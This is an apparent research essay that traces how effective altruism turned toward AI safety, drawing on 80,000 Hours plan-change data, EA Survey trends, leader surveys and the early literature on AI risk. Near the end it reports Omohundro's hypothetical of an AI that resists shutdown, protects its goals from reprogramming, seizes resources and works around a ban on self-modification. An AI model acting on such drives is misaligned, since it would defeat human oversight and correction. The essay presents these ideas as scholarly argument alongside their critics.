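Respondents could name several causes, and Todd scaled the answers to add up to 100%. Someone who ticked both AI and movement building therefore contributes to both totals, so 430 is closer to a measure of effort than a count of people. Respondents also described their own work, so the figure could include a student reading about AI safety or an engineer at an ordinary technology company who hoped to move into the field later.

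That probably explains why Todd's total is so high. Even if every organisation on McAleese's two lists had always been its present size, they would have employed about 350 people in 2019, and many of those people had no connection to effective altruism.

### Career changes credited to 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours recorded a "significant plan change" when someone said its advice had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would do more good. These changes should be a more direct measure of movement into the field. It had recorded 1,854 of them by November 2016, according to its *End of year update on plan changes* (2016).

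80,000 Hours staff gave their top rating to 32 career changes in 2015 and 2016, few of which involved AI. Two of these people went into AI safety research, one into building up the field and one into graduate study in machine learning. Sixteen took jobs at effective altruist organisations. In a broader group of 415 people who had changed plans, 26% said they meant to work on risks from AI and 36% on health in poor countries, though they could choose more than one area. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first and health last in its guide that year, but many of the people it influenced had not followed that ranking.

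AI took a much larger share in 2017. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) reports 50 new changes with a rating of 10 and describes technical AI safety as the largest focus, but doesn't give AI's exact share. The largest group outside AI was the nine people who went to effective altruist organisations, so biological risks must have attracted no more than nine. Another four people chose to earn money to donate. If the remaining categories were small, AI accounted for more than half of the 50, compared with an eighth of the top-rated changes in the previous two years.

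Part of that rise came from how 80,000 Hours chose whom to help. In 2017 it stopped giving workshops and moved two staff members to one-on-one coaching. About 3,000 people visited its AI profile each month, and an offer of help at the end of the profile brought in one or two very promising candidates a month. In September 2017, 225 people applied for coaching of any kind. Staff coached 41 and expected about four of them to make a top-rated change within six months, and eight within 18 months.

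Growth then stopped for a while. 80,000 Hours (2021) reported that it had probably produced fewer plan changes in 2018 or 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. Its best explanation was that its audience had grown so quickly between 2015 and 2017 that it had already reached many of the people who were easiest to persuade.

### How the impact ratings distort the count

80,000 Hours wanted to know how much good its advice did, and a raw total would count a small donation pledge the same as a new career. So from October 2015 it rated each change people made because of its advice at 0.1, 1 or 10 points, and it later added ratings of 100 and 1,000. Todd explained the scale in *80,000 Hours annual review released* (2017), an online discussion. A typical 1 was someone who took the Giving What We Can pledge because of 80,000 Hours, and a 10 was a change that staff valued as much as ten of those.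 He valued a 1 at about $7,000 in donations and a 100 at more than $1 million.

The sum of these ratings is the number of "impact-adjusted" plan changes. The totals that 80,000 Hours gave for 2013 to 2018 show how little this number has to do with how many people moved:

| Rating | People | Points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,986 | 1,986 | 31% |
| 10 | 133 | 1,330 | 21% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 32% |
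| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 16% |

(The table leaves out a few downgrades and changes that staff thought had done harm.)

Twenty-one people, or 1% of the total, earned almost half of the points. One person earned as many points as 1,000 people who took the pledge. The points total fell in 2018, but it would have risen by 31% if that person's 2017 rating were left out. Staff also revised old ratings and added the difference to the current year's total, so a person who changed jobs in 2015 could raise the total for 2017.

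The ratings have a worse problem as a measure of the shift toward AI, because they depended on how valuable staff thought the new career was. A successful move into one of their "priority paths", such as AI policy or technical AI safety, usually earned at least 10 points. If staff became more convinced that AI mattered, they could give more points to the same number of people entering the field. Part of the increase in the total would then come from the organisation's change of opinion.

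To make the ratings, staff also had to guess what each person would have done without 80,000 Hours. Many would have made the same move a few years later. Michael Page, a lawyer who went on to work on AI policy at OpenAI and CSET, estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought him into this kind of work about two years earlier. In the 2017 discussion, a reader asked what the employer would have done otherwise. If an effective altruist organisation has several good applicants, persuading one of them to apply adds only the difference between that person and the runner-up. Todd replied that these organisations were short of talented people and valued extra staff highly even after allowing for this.

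80,000 Hours later wrote in *Our mistakes* that it had been too credulous about how easy it is to cause career changes. The count of top-rated changes is still useful evidence that dozens of people turned toward AI around 2017, though it can't show how many would have done so anyway.

### Who moved, and what influenced them

Over half of the people whom 80,000 Hours moved toward technical AI safety in 2017 had similar stories. They were in their early or mid twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and knew about effective altruism but weren't active in it. They read about AI safety on the 80,000 Hours website, found it more concrete about next steps than other sources, and then applied for coaching.

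In early 2015, Frances Ding, a Harvard undergraduate studying biology and computer science, was fairly sure she would become a doctor. According to 80,000 Hours (2016), she came to think that controlling advanced AI was a real problem but could not see how to help. She then became convinced that it was a practical career through online articles, a workshop and coaching in Boston in April 2016, and encouragement from her professors.

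The same review has a case study of Ben Garfinkel, who later questioned whether the movement had good enough reasons for its interest in AI. He was about to graduate from Yale and was considering further study in quantum cryptography when he met Robert Wiblin at an 80,000 Hours event. Wiblin told him that AI risk deserved to be taken seriously and recommended *Superintelligence*. Garfinkel, at least, read this long written argument before he changed his career plans and took a research job in the movement.

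80,000 Hours cited EA Survey results showing its growing influence on the wider movement. Of the people who got involved in effective altruism in 2018, 25% had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours, up from 9% of those who joined in 2016. 80,000 Hours was also the most common answer when the survey asked what had got people involved. These questions were about joining the movement, so the answers don't show why members later chose AI.

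Open Philanthropy asked more directly in 2020, when it surveyed people who were doing or interested in work on the long-term future. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that he ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led the funder's grantmaking in that area. They asked respondents in several ways what had been important in bringing them toward this work. Open Philanthropy and its advisers had chosen people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. The answers can therefore help a funder decide what to support, but they cover only people it already thought highly of and leave out anyone who tried to enter the field and gave up.

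### Training and the wait for jobs

Money can move within weeks of a donor's decision, but a career change usually takes years. On average, people who reported a top-rated change to 80,000 Hours had first used its website about two years earlier. Many then started a doctorate. By the end of 2017, more than 15 people were in graduate school aiming for technical AI safety research because of 80,000 Hours, and only one had published a paper in the field. Staff thought 40% of that year's top-rated changes had begun to do any good, compared with 72% the year before, when fewer people were going into research.

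Someone who first read the AI profile in April 2016 might therefore settle on a new career in 2018, finish a doctorate in 2023, and only then appear in a count of full-time researchers, five years after making the decision.

By the end of 2016, 80,000 Hours had identified 46 people who had studied a relevant subject, worried about existential risk and wanted to do technical AI safety research, and it had found a machine learning researcher to mentor them. One of the 46 had taken a job at a leading AI company and another at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

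Shorter programmes followed. AI Safety Camp, first held in 2018, put newcomers into small teams to try out a research project. AGI Safety Fundamentals, which started in 2021, was an online course of readings and group discussions. MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced researchers, also started in 2021, according to McAleese's list. All three started too late to have trained many of the people working in the field by 2021, but they made it easier to test an interest before spending years on a degree.

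New researchers also need someone to employ them. FLI awarded its first large round of AI grants in 2015, but Farquhar assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. On that schedule, the average dollar paid for work about two years after the award. He warned that slow hiring could also hold back spending at new university centres, however much money they had.

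Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in AI grants in 2016, well over the $6.6 million that Farquhar estimated the whole field spent that year. Half of the grant money went to the new centre at Berkeley, to be spent over five years. Open Philanthropy itself did little hiring in 2016, even though its grants for all causes rose from under $20 million to over $100 million.

Between 2016 and 2021, the trend in Open Philanthropy's AI awards rose almost fivefold. Over the same years, the number of technical researchers grew by a factor of 2.4 if organisations were always their present size, or about three if they grew steadily. McAleese's non-technical list also shows about a threefold rise under the first assumption. Funding grew faster than headcount partly because some grants had not yet turned into jobs and partly because of higher pay. Farquhar estimated that a researcher who left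 a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might cost ten times as much, which raises spending without adding anyone to the field.

Todd estimated that in 2019 AI received 18% of the work of highly engaged effective altruists but only 10% of the movement's funding. Global health received 6% of the work and 44% of the funding, since its donors could pay existing charities to hand out more of the same aid. Biosecurity received slightly more money than AI but had fewer than 100 people. AI safety could draw on students and on researchers paid by technology companies, so effective altruist donors did not have to fund everyone who moved into it.

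## Surveys: what effective altruists and their leaders ranked first

Global poverty came first in every survey of effective altruists from 2014 to 2020, even though 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016. Support for AI safety rose over those years but did not catch up with global poverty until the 2020s. In 2019, leaders of effective altruist organisations already wanted more than half of the movement's resources to go to the long-term future.

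Volunteers started the EA Survey in 2014, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, later took it over. Nobody has a list of all effective altruists to sample from, so the survey team spreads links through newsletters, forums, Facebook groups and friends. The team asks respondents whether they could be described, "however loosely", as effective altruists, and analyses the answers of those who say yes.

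### What each survey asked and found

The 2014 survey asked people which causes they supported and let them tick as many as they liked. Hurford, Reese and colleagues, in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, report that 579 of the 813 members ticked poverty and 332 ticked AI risk. Since 2015, people have rated each cause on a five-step scale:

1. It should get no resources.
2. It is not a priority but should get some resources.
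3. It deserves significant resources, but less than the top priorities.
4. It should be a near-top priority.
5. It should be the top priority.

| Survey | People | Poverty as top priority | AI as top priority | Order by mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | 71% supported it | 41% supported it | No scale |
| 2015 | 2,352 | 37% | At most 9.4% | Poverty clearly first |
| 2017 | About 1,470 | 41% | 16% | Poverty first |
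| 2018 | 2,455 | Most common choice | 23% of men, 9% of women | Poverty first |
| 2019 | 2,033 | Most common choice | Third, just behind climate change | Poverty first, AI third |
| 2020 | | | | Poverty first, AI joint second |
| 2022 | About 3,000 | | | Poverty and AI highest |
| 2024 | About 1,850 | 30% | 35% | AI and poverty level |

According to .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, research into priorities came second with 9.4%, so AI got at most that share. There was no survey in 2016. In 2017, 601 people put poverty first and 237 put AI first.

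AI and poverty were closer in mean rating than in top choices. In 2018 both means fell between 3 and 4, although the median was 4 for poverty and 3 for AI. By 2024 both means were just under 4.

Outright opposition to AI work also fell well before AI safety became members' favourite cause. McCormick (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, found that about 6% of respondents thought AI should get no resources, down from about 16% in the earlier surveys. The 16% presumably comes from 2015, since the 2014 survey had no such option.

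### Why the yearly figures don't line up

The 2014 results can't be compared directly with the later ones. In 2014, 41% ticked a box for AI risk, which might mean anything from "worth some money" to "the most important problem in the world". In 2017, 16% put it first, but that does not mean AI was more popular in 2014.

The share choosing a cause as the top priority is also hard to compare from year to year, because the survey asked for one top priority but accepted several. In 2019, 476 people gave global poverty the top rating, which is 22% of all top ratings, 23% of the people who rated any cause, and 28% of the people who gave at least one top rating. Part of the drop from 41% in 2017 to 22% in 2019 may come from dividing by a different total.

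The list of causes changed too. In 2015 and 2017 it had AI and one other option for the far future. The 2018 survey added biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks as separate causes, and the 2020 survey added "broad longtermism" and movement building but dropped improved rationality. Each new option can reduce the number of people who choose a similar cause first. For example, a longtermist who would have picked AI from a short list might pick biosecurity from a longer one.

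The survey listed AI separately from the other far-future option. In 2017 a reader of the results argued that it was at least as reasonable to combine the two, just as the survey already grouped health, education and economic aid under poverty. In the chart she used, the combined far-future group appeared to be the largest, but the survey team had posted the wrong chart. On the corrected figures, the two options together had at most 387 supporters, compared with 601 for poverty.

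In 2019, survey respondents also had to choose one of five broad areas. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* reports that 41% chose the long-term future and 32% chose global poverty. Most of these respondents had just rated individual causes, and poverty was the most popular. So whether poverty or the long-term future ranked first in 2019 depends on the question. The result also doesn't show that opinion had changed since 2018, because the question about broad areas was new.

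Mean ratings are a better guide to the trend. People rate each cause separately, so adding nuclear security to the list need not lower anyone's rating of AI. Some options were worded slightly differently in 2015 and 2017 but meant the same thing, so comparisons from 2015 onward are reasonable, though those from 2018 onward are safer. When the survey team compared mean ratings in 2020, it concluded that the clearest changes since 2015 were a steady fall for global poverty and rises for AI risk and animal welfare. It warned that these changes might have come from different people answering the survey rather than from people changing their views.

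In 2014, about half of the respondents whose route to the survey the team could trace had come from LessWrong. In 2017, 19 out of 856 had, or 2% (McGeoch and Hurford 2017). Such samples can mislead when response rates differ between sources. McGeoch and Hurford give a hypothetical example in which 400 of the 500 effective altruists on a website, all men, answer the survey, but only 100 of the 1,000 in a Facebook group, all women, do. The sample is then 80% male, although men make up only a third of the population.

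LessWrong readers tend to favour AI safety, so this change probably made the growth in support look smaller than it was. In 2014, 45.5% of respondents who came from LessWrong supported work on existential risk, compared with 40% of those from the main Facebook group. With that gap, replacing almost half of the sample with people like the Facebook group would have lowered measured support by about 3 percentage points. By 2019, LessWrong members were about 20 points more likely than similar non-members to choose the long-term future, and with that gap the same replacement would lower measured support by nearly 10 points.

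Support for AI also varied by location. In 2017, 63% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area called AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 45% elsewhere. Bay Area residents were only 3.7% of all respondents but 9.6% of those who put AI first. If a larger share of respondents came from the Bay Area one year, measured support for AI would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

The 2018 survey moved to a new website and dropped a short "donations only" version previously offered to past respondents, according to *EA Survey 2018 Series*. Outsiders could check the 2017 results because the team had put anonymised answers online. *Please take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020) announced that the team would stop publishing anonymised answers, so readers have had to rely on the team's own analysis of the later trend.

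### Changed minds, new members and departures

A rising average doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was persuaded. Suppose a movement has 100 members, of whom 30 rate AI at 4 and 70 rate it at 3, so the mean is 3.3. Any of these events would raise it to 3.4:

| What happens | Members rating AI at 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ten members change their rating from 3 to 4 | 40 of 100 | 3.4 |
| Fifty people join, 30 of whom rate AI at 4 | 60 of 150 | 3.4 |
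| Twenty-five members who rate AI at 3 leave | 30 of 75 | 3.4 |
| Twenty members change from 3 to 4, and 100 people join, 30 of whom rate AI at 4 | 80 of 200 | 3.4 |

The second and third rows show the composition effect, since nobody changes their mind in either. In the last row, the original members' mean rises by 0.2, but newcomers hide half of that rise.

The best way to tell whether individuals changed their minds is to survey the same people twice. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (Hurford and Barnett 2017) matched 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017. Over those two years, 36 of them came to see AI as a top or near-top priority and 7 stopped doing so, a net gain of 29. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to go either way, a split that lopsided would happen only about once in 100,000 tries. AI gained more than any other cause, while other far-future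 causes gained 14 and politics lost 13.

By the same measure, 17 people moved away from global poverty and 9 moved toward it, a net loss of only 8 that could easily be chance. But 35 people stopped calling poverty the single top priority and only 11 started, which is very unlikely to be chance. Many effective altruists seem to have moved poverty down one step while still thinking it very important. The change at the top of the scale was less clear for AI, where 24 people started calling it their top priority and 13 stopped.

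So people in this group did change their minds, but the group is small and unusual. The 184 were less than a tenth of the 2015 sample, and they had stayed interested enough to fill in a long questionnaire twice. Anyone who had left the movement because its members talked too much about AI would be missing.

Newcomers probably lowered average support for AI in 2017. Hurford and Barnett split that year's respondents by when they had first heard of effective altruism. Those who had heard of it by 2013 were about evenly divided on whether AI was a top or near-top priority, and later arrivals favored AI less. Newcomers also favored poverty more than veterans did. This seems to match the last row of the table, in which older members change their views and the arrival of new members partly hides the change.

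Hurford and Barnett took the difference as a sign that longer exposure to the movement makes people more sympathetic to AI safety. But the veterans might have been different from the start, since many early members came from LessWrong, where AI risk had been a familiar subject for years. Hurford and Barnett checked this possibility for support for poverty as a cause. They found that newcomers in 2015 had been less keen on it than veterans, the reverse of 2017, so successive groups of recruits evidently arrived with different views. In 2018, once the team had accounted for factors such as membership of LessWrong and the EA Forum, the year people first heard of the movement had little bearing on the causes they chose.

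Later recruits may have raised AI's ratings in the surveys. Moss, in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, found that 80,000 Hours had become the largest source of newcomers, introducing 17% of those who first heard of the movement in 2018 or 2019. (80,000 Hours had cited 25% for people who joined in 2018.) Respondents who got involved through 80,000 Hours had about 1.9 times the odds of other respondents of giving AI a high rating. 80,000 Hours, which ranked AI first, was therefore bringing in a growing share of the survey's respondents.

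The 2019 survey also asked people whether they had changed cause since joining. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said they had. Among those who described their old cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. About half of those who had changed chose the long-term future when made to choose a broad area.

These answers roughly show where the 2019 respondents started. About 32% chose global poverty, and 84% of those had never changed cause, which makes 27% of the sample. Another 24% had left global poverty (57% of 42%). So about half of the sample had started with poverty, compared with the third who chose it in 2019. The long-term future was the choice of 41%, and 45% of those had never changed, so only about 18% of the sample had chosen it all along. Some of the others may have moved between two long-term causes, such as from AI to biosecurity, and people don't always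 remember their old views accurately. Still, these estimates suggest that much of the movement's longtermism came from people who had joined for other reasons.

These results don't count people who had left the movement. One reader of the 2020 results said that many acquaintances had lost interest partly because they saw the movement as "obsessed" with speculation about the future. The survey team thought such departures might well explain part of the pattern. In 2019, disagreement over causes was the second most common reason respondents gave for having become less interested in effective altruism, though these respondents still cared enough to answer the survey.

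### The most engaged members

Since 2019 the survey has asked people how involved they are, from 1 (has heard of effective altruism but does nothing with it) to 5 (heavily involved, perhaps running a group or working at one of its organisations). The more engaged people are, the more they favour AI and the less they favour global poverty and climate change. In the 2020 survey this held even when comparing people who had joined in the same year, so time spent in the movement doesn't fully explain it.

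This has at least three possible explanations. Taking part may expose people to good arguments for AI safety. People who dislike the focus on AI may leave before they become very involved. Or the movement may offer more to people who already care about AI, such as coaching, grants and jobs. In 2019, people who had received 80,000 Hours coaching were 15 percentage points more likely than similar respondents to choose the long-term future. But 80,000 Hours gave priority to people suited to AI work when choosing whom to coach, so the coaching itself may explain only part of that difference.

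We can't tell from the survey which explanation matters most. Rethink Priorities found that all the characteristics it measured, taken together, explained no more than about 15% of the variation in people's choices. Members of the same groups often disagreed, and a person's involvement poorly predicts which cause they will pick.

### What leaders wanted

The Centre for Effective Altruism holds a yearly meeting, the Leaders Forum, for people who work at the movement's organisations. Attendees answered surveys in 2017, 2018 and 2019 about which causes deserved money and which kinds of staff were hardest to find. Since people attended by invitation, the choice of organisations strongly influenced the answers.

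80,000 Hours ran the 2017 survey in August. In the discussion of its *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, Jacy Reese, who had helped analyse the 2014 membership survey, sorted the 36 people surveyed by their organisation's cause. He counted 14 from organisations that support the movement or study priorities, 12.5 from far-future groups, 3 from poverty groups and 1.5 from animal groups, plus 5 people with no affiliation. (He split one organisation evenly between animals and the far future.) With about four times as many people from far-future groups as from poverty groups, the survey was likely to favour the far future.

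Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said he had looked for organisations that had full-time staff and had helped to found effective altruism, been set up by strong supporters of the movement, or come to be led mostly by such supporters. The Against Malaria Foundation didn't qualify, although effective altruists gave more to it than to any other charity. Reese had already argued that the survey should have included the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, because its founders had based it explicitly on the movement's principles. Wiblin agreed that GiveWell was under-represented. It had a huge budget, but its staff had given him only one vote on causes because they lacked a firm enough view to answer in numbers.

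Wiblin's rule is a reasonable way to find organisations in the movement, but it favours new fields, where effective altruists had to build organisations themselves, over global health, where they could give to existing charities. A committed donor to malaria nets might have no one at the forum to argue for that choice.

The 2019 survey took place around July. *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler, 2019) describes the invited group as executives, researchers and other experienced staff. Three respondents were large donors or advisers who didn't work at any of the organisations. On average, respondents thought that over the next five years 54% of the movement's resources should go to long-term causes, 24% to near-term ones, 20% to "meta" work, such as building the movement, and 2% to anything else.

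### How far apart leaders and members were

Benjamin Todd argued in *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* that the gap was smaller than critics thought. He looked at the roughly 450 respondents to the 2019 EA Survey who rated their own engagement 5 out of 5. Of these, 48% put a long-term cause first, compared with 54% of the leaders, and 24% of each group put a near-term cause first. He estimated that about 1,000 people in all were this engaged, compared with about 30 at the forum. He thought the real divide was between the movement's core and people who were new or only moderately involved.

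Todd warned that the two groups had answered different questions. Leaders divided up a budget, while members named a favourite cause. If everyone in a group wanted 60% of the money to go to the long-term future and 40% to global poverty, the long-term future would get 60% on a budget question and 100% on a question about favourites. So members whose favourites match the leaders' budget might still want to divide the money quite differently.

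Later surveys asked members to divide up resources too. *EA Survey*, by Elsey and Moss, reports a follow-up in the winter of 2023–24 with about 600 respondents.

| Group | Question | Share for long-term causes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, 2019 | Divide up resources | 54% |
| Most engaged members, 2019 | Name the top cause | 48% |
| All members, 2019 | Choose one broad area | 41% |
| All members, 2023–24 | Divide up resources | 39% |
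| Highly engaged members, 2024 | Divide up resources | 39% |

Leaders wanted about 15 percentage points more for long-term causes than members did on the same type of question. The true gap may be wider, because leaders could set money aside for meta work and the later surveys of members had no category for it. Excluding meta work, leaders allocated 68% of the money to long-term causes, almost 30 points more than members did. Even highly engaged members allocated far less than leaders. The surveys were four or five years apart, though, and the leaders might have answered differently by 2024.

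Members still wanted a lot more for AI safety than it was getting. In the follow-up survey they gave it 23%, more than double its estimated share of the movement's funding in 2019. They also wanted a good deal more for animals, and gave global health 30%, well below its actual share. These preferences make it hard to argue that a few leaders forced the turn toward AI on an unwilling membership, at least by 2023.

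### Whether leaders should represent members

Critics complained each year that the Leaders Forum results did not reflect the wider community, and some said the same of the priorities of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Todd's main reply was that anyone can take the EA Survey, including people who may have read a few articles and never acted on them. He saw no clear reason why the movement should set its priorities by their answers.

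If a cause is better than it first appears, people who have studied it for years should favour it more than newcomers do, and an organisation that followed the newcomers would make worse decisions. But Todd acknowledged that the forum's selection favoured people more interested in longtermism than average, so the leaders' agreement, like that of 80,000 Hours' advisers, is weak evidence.

Reese was more worried about groupthink. The movement encouraged its members to give weight to what its leaders believed. He said the survey had made him wonder whether his own interest in the far future came from following the crowd. Wiblin acknowledged the risk of an "information cascade", in which people copy one another's conclusions until nobody knows how much independent thought went into them. He still thought that anyone surprised by the leaders' answers should shift their own views somewhat toward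 them.

Reese proposed asking leaders to weigh particular arguments instead of causes. Suppose he and Wiblin both favoured the far future only because of Bostrom's calculation of how many people could one day exist. A survey of causes would count two votes for the far future, while a survey of arguments would show that both depended on one calculation. The three surveys don't show how many separate reasons the leaders had for ranking AI so highly, or which texts had persuaded them.

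Publishing the results could also influence what people later believed. In the discussion under *EA Leaders Forum*, a commenter suggested that announcing leaders' opinions may make a movement's thinking more or less centralised. The commenter added that advice to do more or less of something depends on where the adviser thinks the movement stands, so two leaders with the same ideal could recommend opposite changes.

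Others cared more about who would feel welcome. Rethink Priorities cited the philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing on poverty had drawn many people to effective altruism. He had warned that making existential risk the movement's public face would threaten its broad base. Deferring to the best-informed members doesn't answer this concern, because the movement could lose donors who came to fight malaria even if those members are right about AI.

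### After 2020

About 3,000 people rated causes at the end of 2022, and Elsey and Moss found that ratings of AI risk had risen steadily since 2019. AI risk and global poverty now had the two highest mean ratings, with biosecurity close behind. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk highest.

Highly engaged respondents were also more likely to give their highest rating only to a long-term cause (47%, against 26% of the less engaged) and less likely to give it only to a near-term one (13%, against 31%). About a quarter of the whole sample gave their highest rating to both a long-term and a near-term cause, which means that many effective altruists did not see AI and poverty as rivals.

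In *EA Survey 2024* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), 35% of respondents called AI a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty, although the two mean ratings were level. Only AI and animal welfare had gained since 2022. Both had risen since the ratings began in 2015, while most other causes had risen and then fallen. By 2024 anyone could use a capable chatbot, so the latest gains may be due more to the technology than to anything effective altruists had written before 2021.

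Answers still differed widely by engagement. In 2024, highly engaged respondents gave 30% of resources to near-term work for humans, compared with 46% among less engaged respondents. The survey team could not say how much of this gap came from people changing their views as they became more involved.

One reader asked why the survey treated AI as a long-term cause when many effective altruists expected dangerous systems within ten years. Someone with that view could support AI safety to protect people already alive. Pedersen and Moss replied that respondents who rated AI highly gave much more to the long-term category than others did, and were more likely to agree that the very long-term future matters most. But average agreement with that statement had fallen slightly since 2022, while support for AI had risen.

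## When the written arguments for AI risk appeared

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, made a book-length case for AI risk. An April 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy was the first of the main texts to do four things together: set out the premises one by one, relate them to modern machine learning, answer objections and give a probability of catastrophe. Most of the texts in between did one or two of these well.

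Each of these four features makes an argument easier to check. If the premises are separate, a reader can reject one and see how much of the argument still holds. Links to machine learning let engineers compare the argument with systems they have built, and replies to objections show whether the author has answered the best criticism. A probability is harder to reinterpret later than a phrase like "serious risk". But a text can have all four features and still be wrong, and a good technical paper may need none of them.

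### The texts of 2008

The basic idea dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". In their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) class most writing from before 2000 as speculation. Yudkowsky began writing about the subject for MIRI's predecessor in 2000, and Bostrom described the paperclip factory in a short paper in 2003. But in a draft chapter on AI for a book about global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that as far as he could tell there were "no existing major works to cite".

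Oxford University Press published the chapter two years later as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Much of it explains why people misjudge minds unlike their own. If a complex organ needed ten genes, and half the population had each one, only one individual in 1,024 would have the full set. Complex organs can therefore evolve only when nearly everyone carries the genes for them. As a result, humans share almost all their mental machinery, and they expect other minds to have it too. AI designs could vary far more than human brains do, so knowing that a machine is intelligent tells us very little about its aims.

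Yudkowsky also compared building AI with building bridges. Engineers can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons because they choose a design they understand. He feared that AI researchers would instead accumulate algorithms that worked, without understanding why they did, and would wrongly believe that the result was friendly. This is a fair description of how deep learning later developed. He retold a story, probably a legend, about a neural network that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs but had only learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

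The chapter explains why a machine could have strange aims better than it explains why one probably would. Yudkowsky gave no odds of catastrophe because nobody had statistics or a tested model. He thought this lack of data made AI more worrying than asteroids, but it is a reason to be less sure of any estimate of the risk, high or low.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, wrote something closer to a proof. He posted a paper in November 2007, and a conference volume carried it in February 2008. In the abstract, Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defined "drives" as tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He gave a ten-minute version in Memphis that March, using a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), goes through these steps:

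1. The robot has reason to improve its own software, since a better algorithm helps it win every game from then on.
2. A bad change could alter its goal and spoil all its later behaviour, judged by the goal it has now. Before changing itself, it should therefore work out exactly what it is aiming for and record this as a utility function, a rule that scores how desirable each outcome is.
3. It should make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles and wasting fuel.
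4. It should protect the utility function from tampering, because a robot that someone has reprogrammed to want something else will win fewer games.
5. It should resist being switched off, for the same reason.
6. It should gather computers, energy and other resources, whoever they belong to.

Omohundro argued that if programmers forbade the robot to change its code, it could treat the ban as one more obstacle and build a second program to do the forbidden work. He also listed three exceptions to the fourth step. In one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, a system might add a desire for revenge to its goals so that its threats would deter attackers.

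Omohundro's argument assumes a system that already plans far ahead and understands its own workings. It relies on a theorem from economics that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and gain nothing in return. The theorem doesn't show that training a machine will produce a consistent agent. Omohundro conceded that markets and evolution remove only the faults that competitors are exploiting, but he expected a self-improving AI to look for all of its faults.

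The strength of these drives is a further problem. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who are sympathetic to this objection, note that states seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. They say the exact force of such arguments is still under investigation. Garfinkel expressed a version of the doubt through an analogy with aeroplanes, noting that most possible designs have an open window somewhere, yet engineers reliably choose designs with none.

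Academic critics were slow to notice these arguments. In *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, the writer recalls finding Omohundro's paper through a Vox article, ten years after the Memphis talk.

One early critic, the economist Robin Hanson, argued at length with Yudkowsky in late 2008 on the blog they shared. MIRI later collected the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in ability.) Yudkowsky relied on the comparison with human evolution to argue that a program able to rewrite itself might make a similar leap inside a single project. Hanson replied that farming and industry each made the world economy grow far faster, but no single farm or factory took over, because ideas spread and producers traded with one another. He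 expected AI to improve through many small advances that firms would share, sell or copy.

The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky included a serious argument against a sudden leap in AI capability, published six years before *Superintelligence*. The debate is harder to use as a written case for AI risk, because its premises are scattered across dozens of posts and neither man persuaded the other.

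### A request for the argument in 2010

In October 2010 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build human-level machines, published an essay criticising what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". He meant the claim that such a machine would probably kill everyone unless its makers had first proved it safe. He wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for the idea. He asked readers to send him one, then put together the best version he could and rejected its premises.

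Goertzel had a professional interest in finding the idea wrong, but he was well informed and had looked. The institute did produce a short paper that year, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues. It was meant to make the case for taking the risks seriously and to suggest some ways to reduce them. Like most writing on the subject, it began with Good's intelligence explosion.

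The philosopher David Chalmers put part of the argument in the form Goertzel wanted. His paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010, has three premises: people will build human-level AI before long; human-level AI will soon lead to AI that exceeds human intelligence; and that AI will soon lead to AI that far exceeds human intelligence. Each premise assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and he thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100.

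Chalmers defended every premise separately and answered objections to each. He concluded that vastly superhuman machines will exist, but said less about whether they would be dangerous. He discussed giving them good values and keeping them inside a simulated world until people knew what they were like. He did not try to show that either approach would fail. The journal devoted a symposium to the paper in 2012, with more than twenty commentaries, though many dealt with consciousness and copying human minds into computers.

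### *Superintelligence* as a written case

Bostrom combined these pieces into the classic argument for AI risk. He took the intelligence explosion from Good, developed Omohundro's drives into what he called instrumental convergence, and added the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Without that thesis, a reader could hope that a very intelligent machine would work out for itself what is good.

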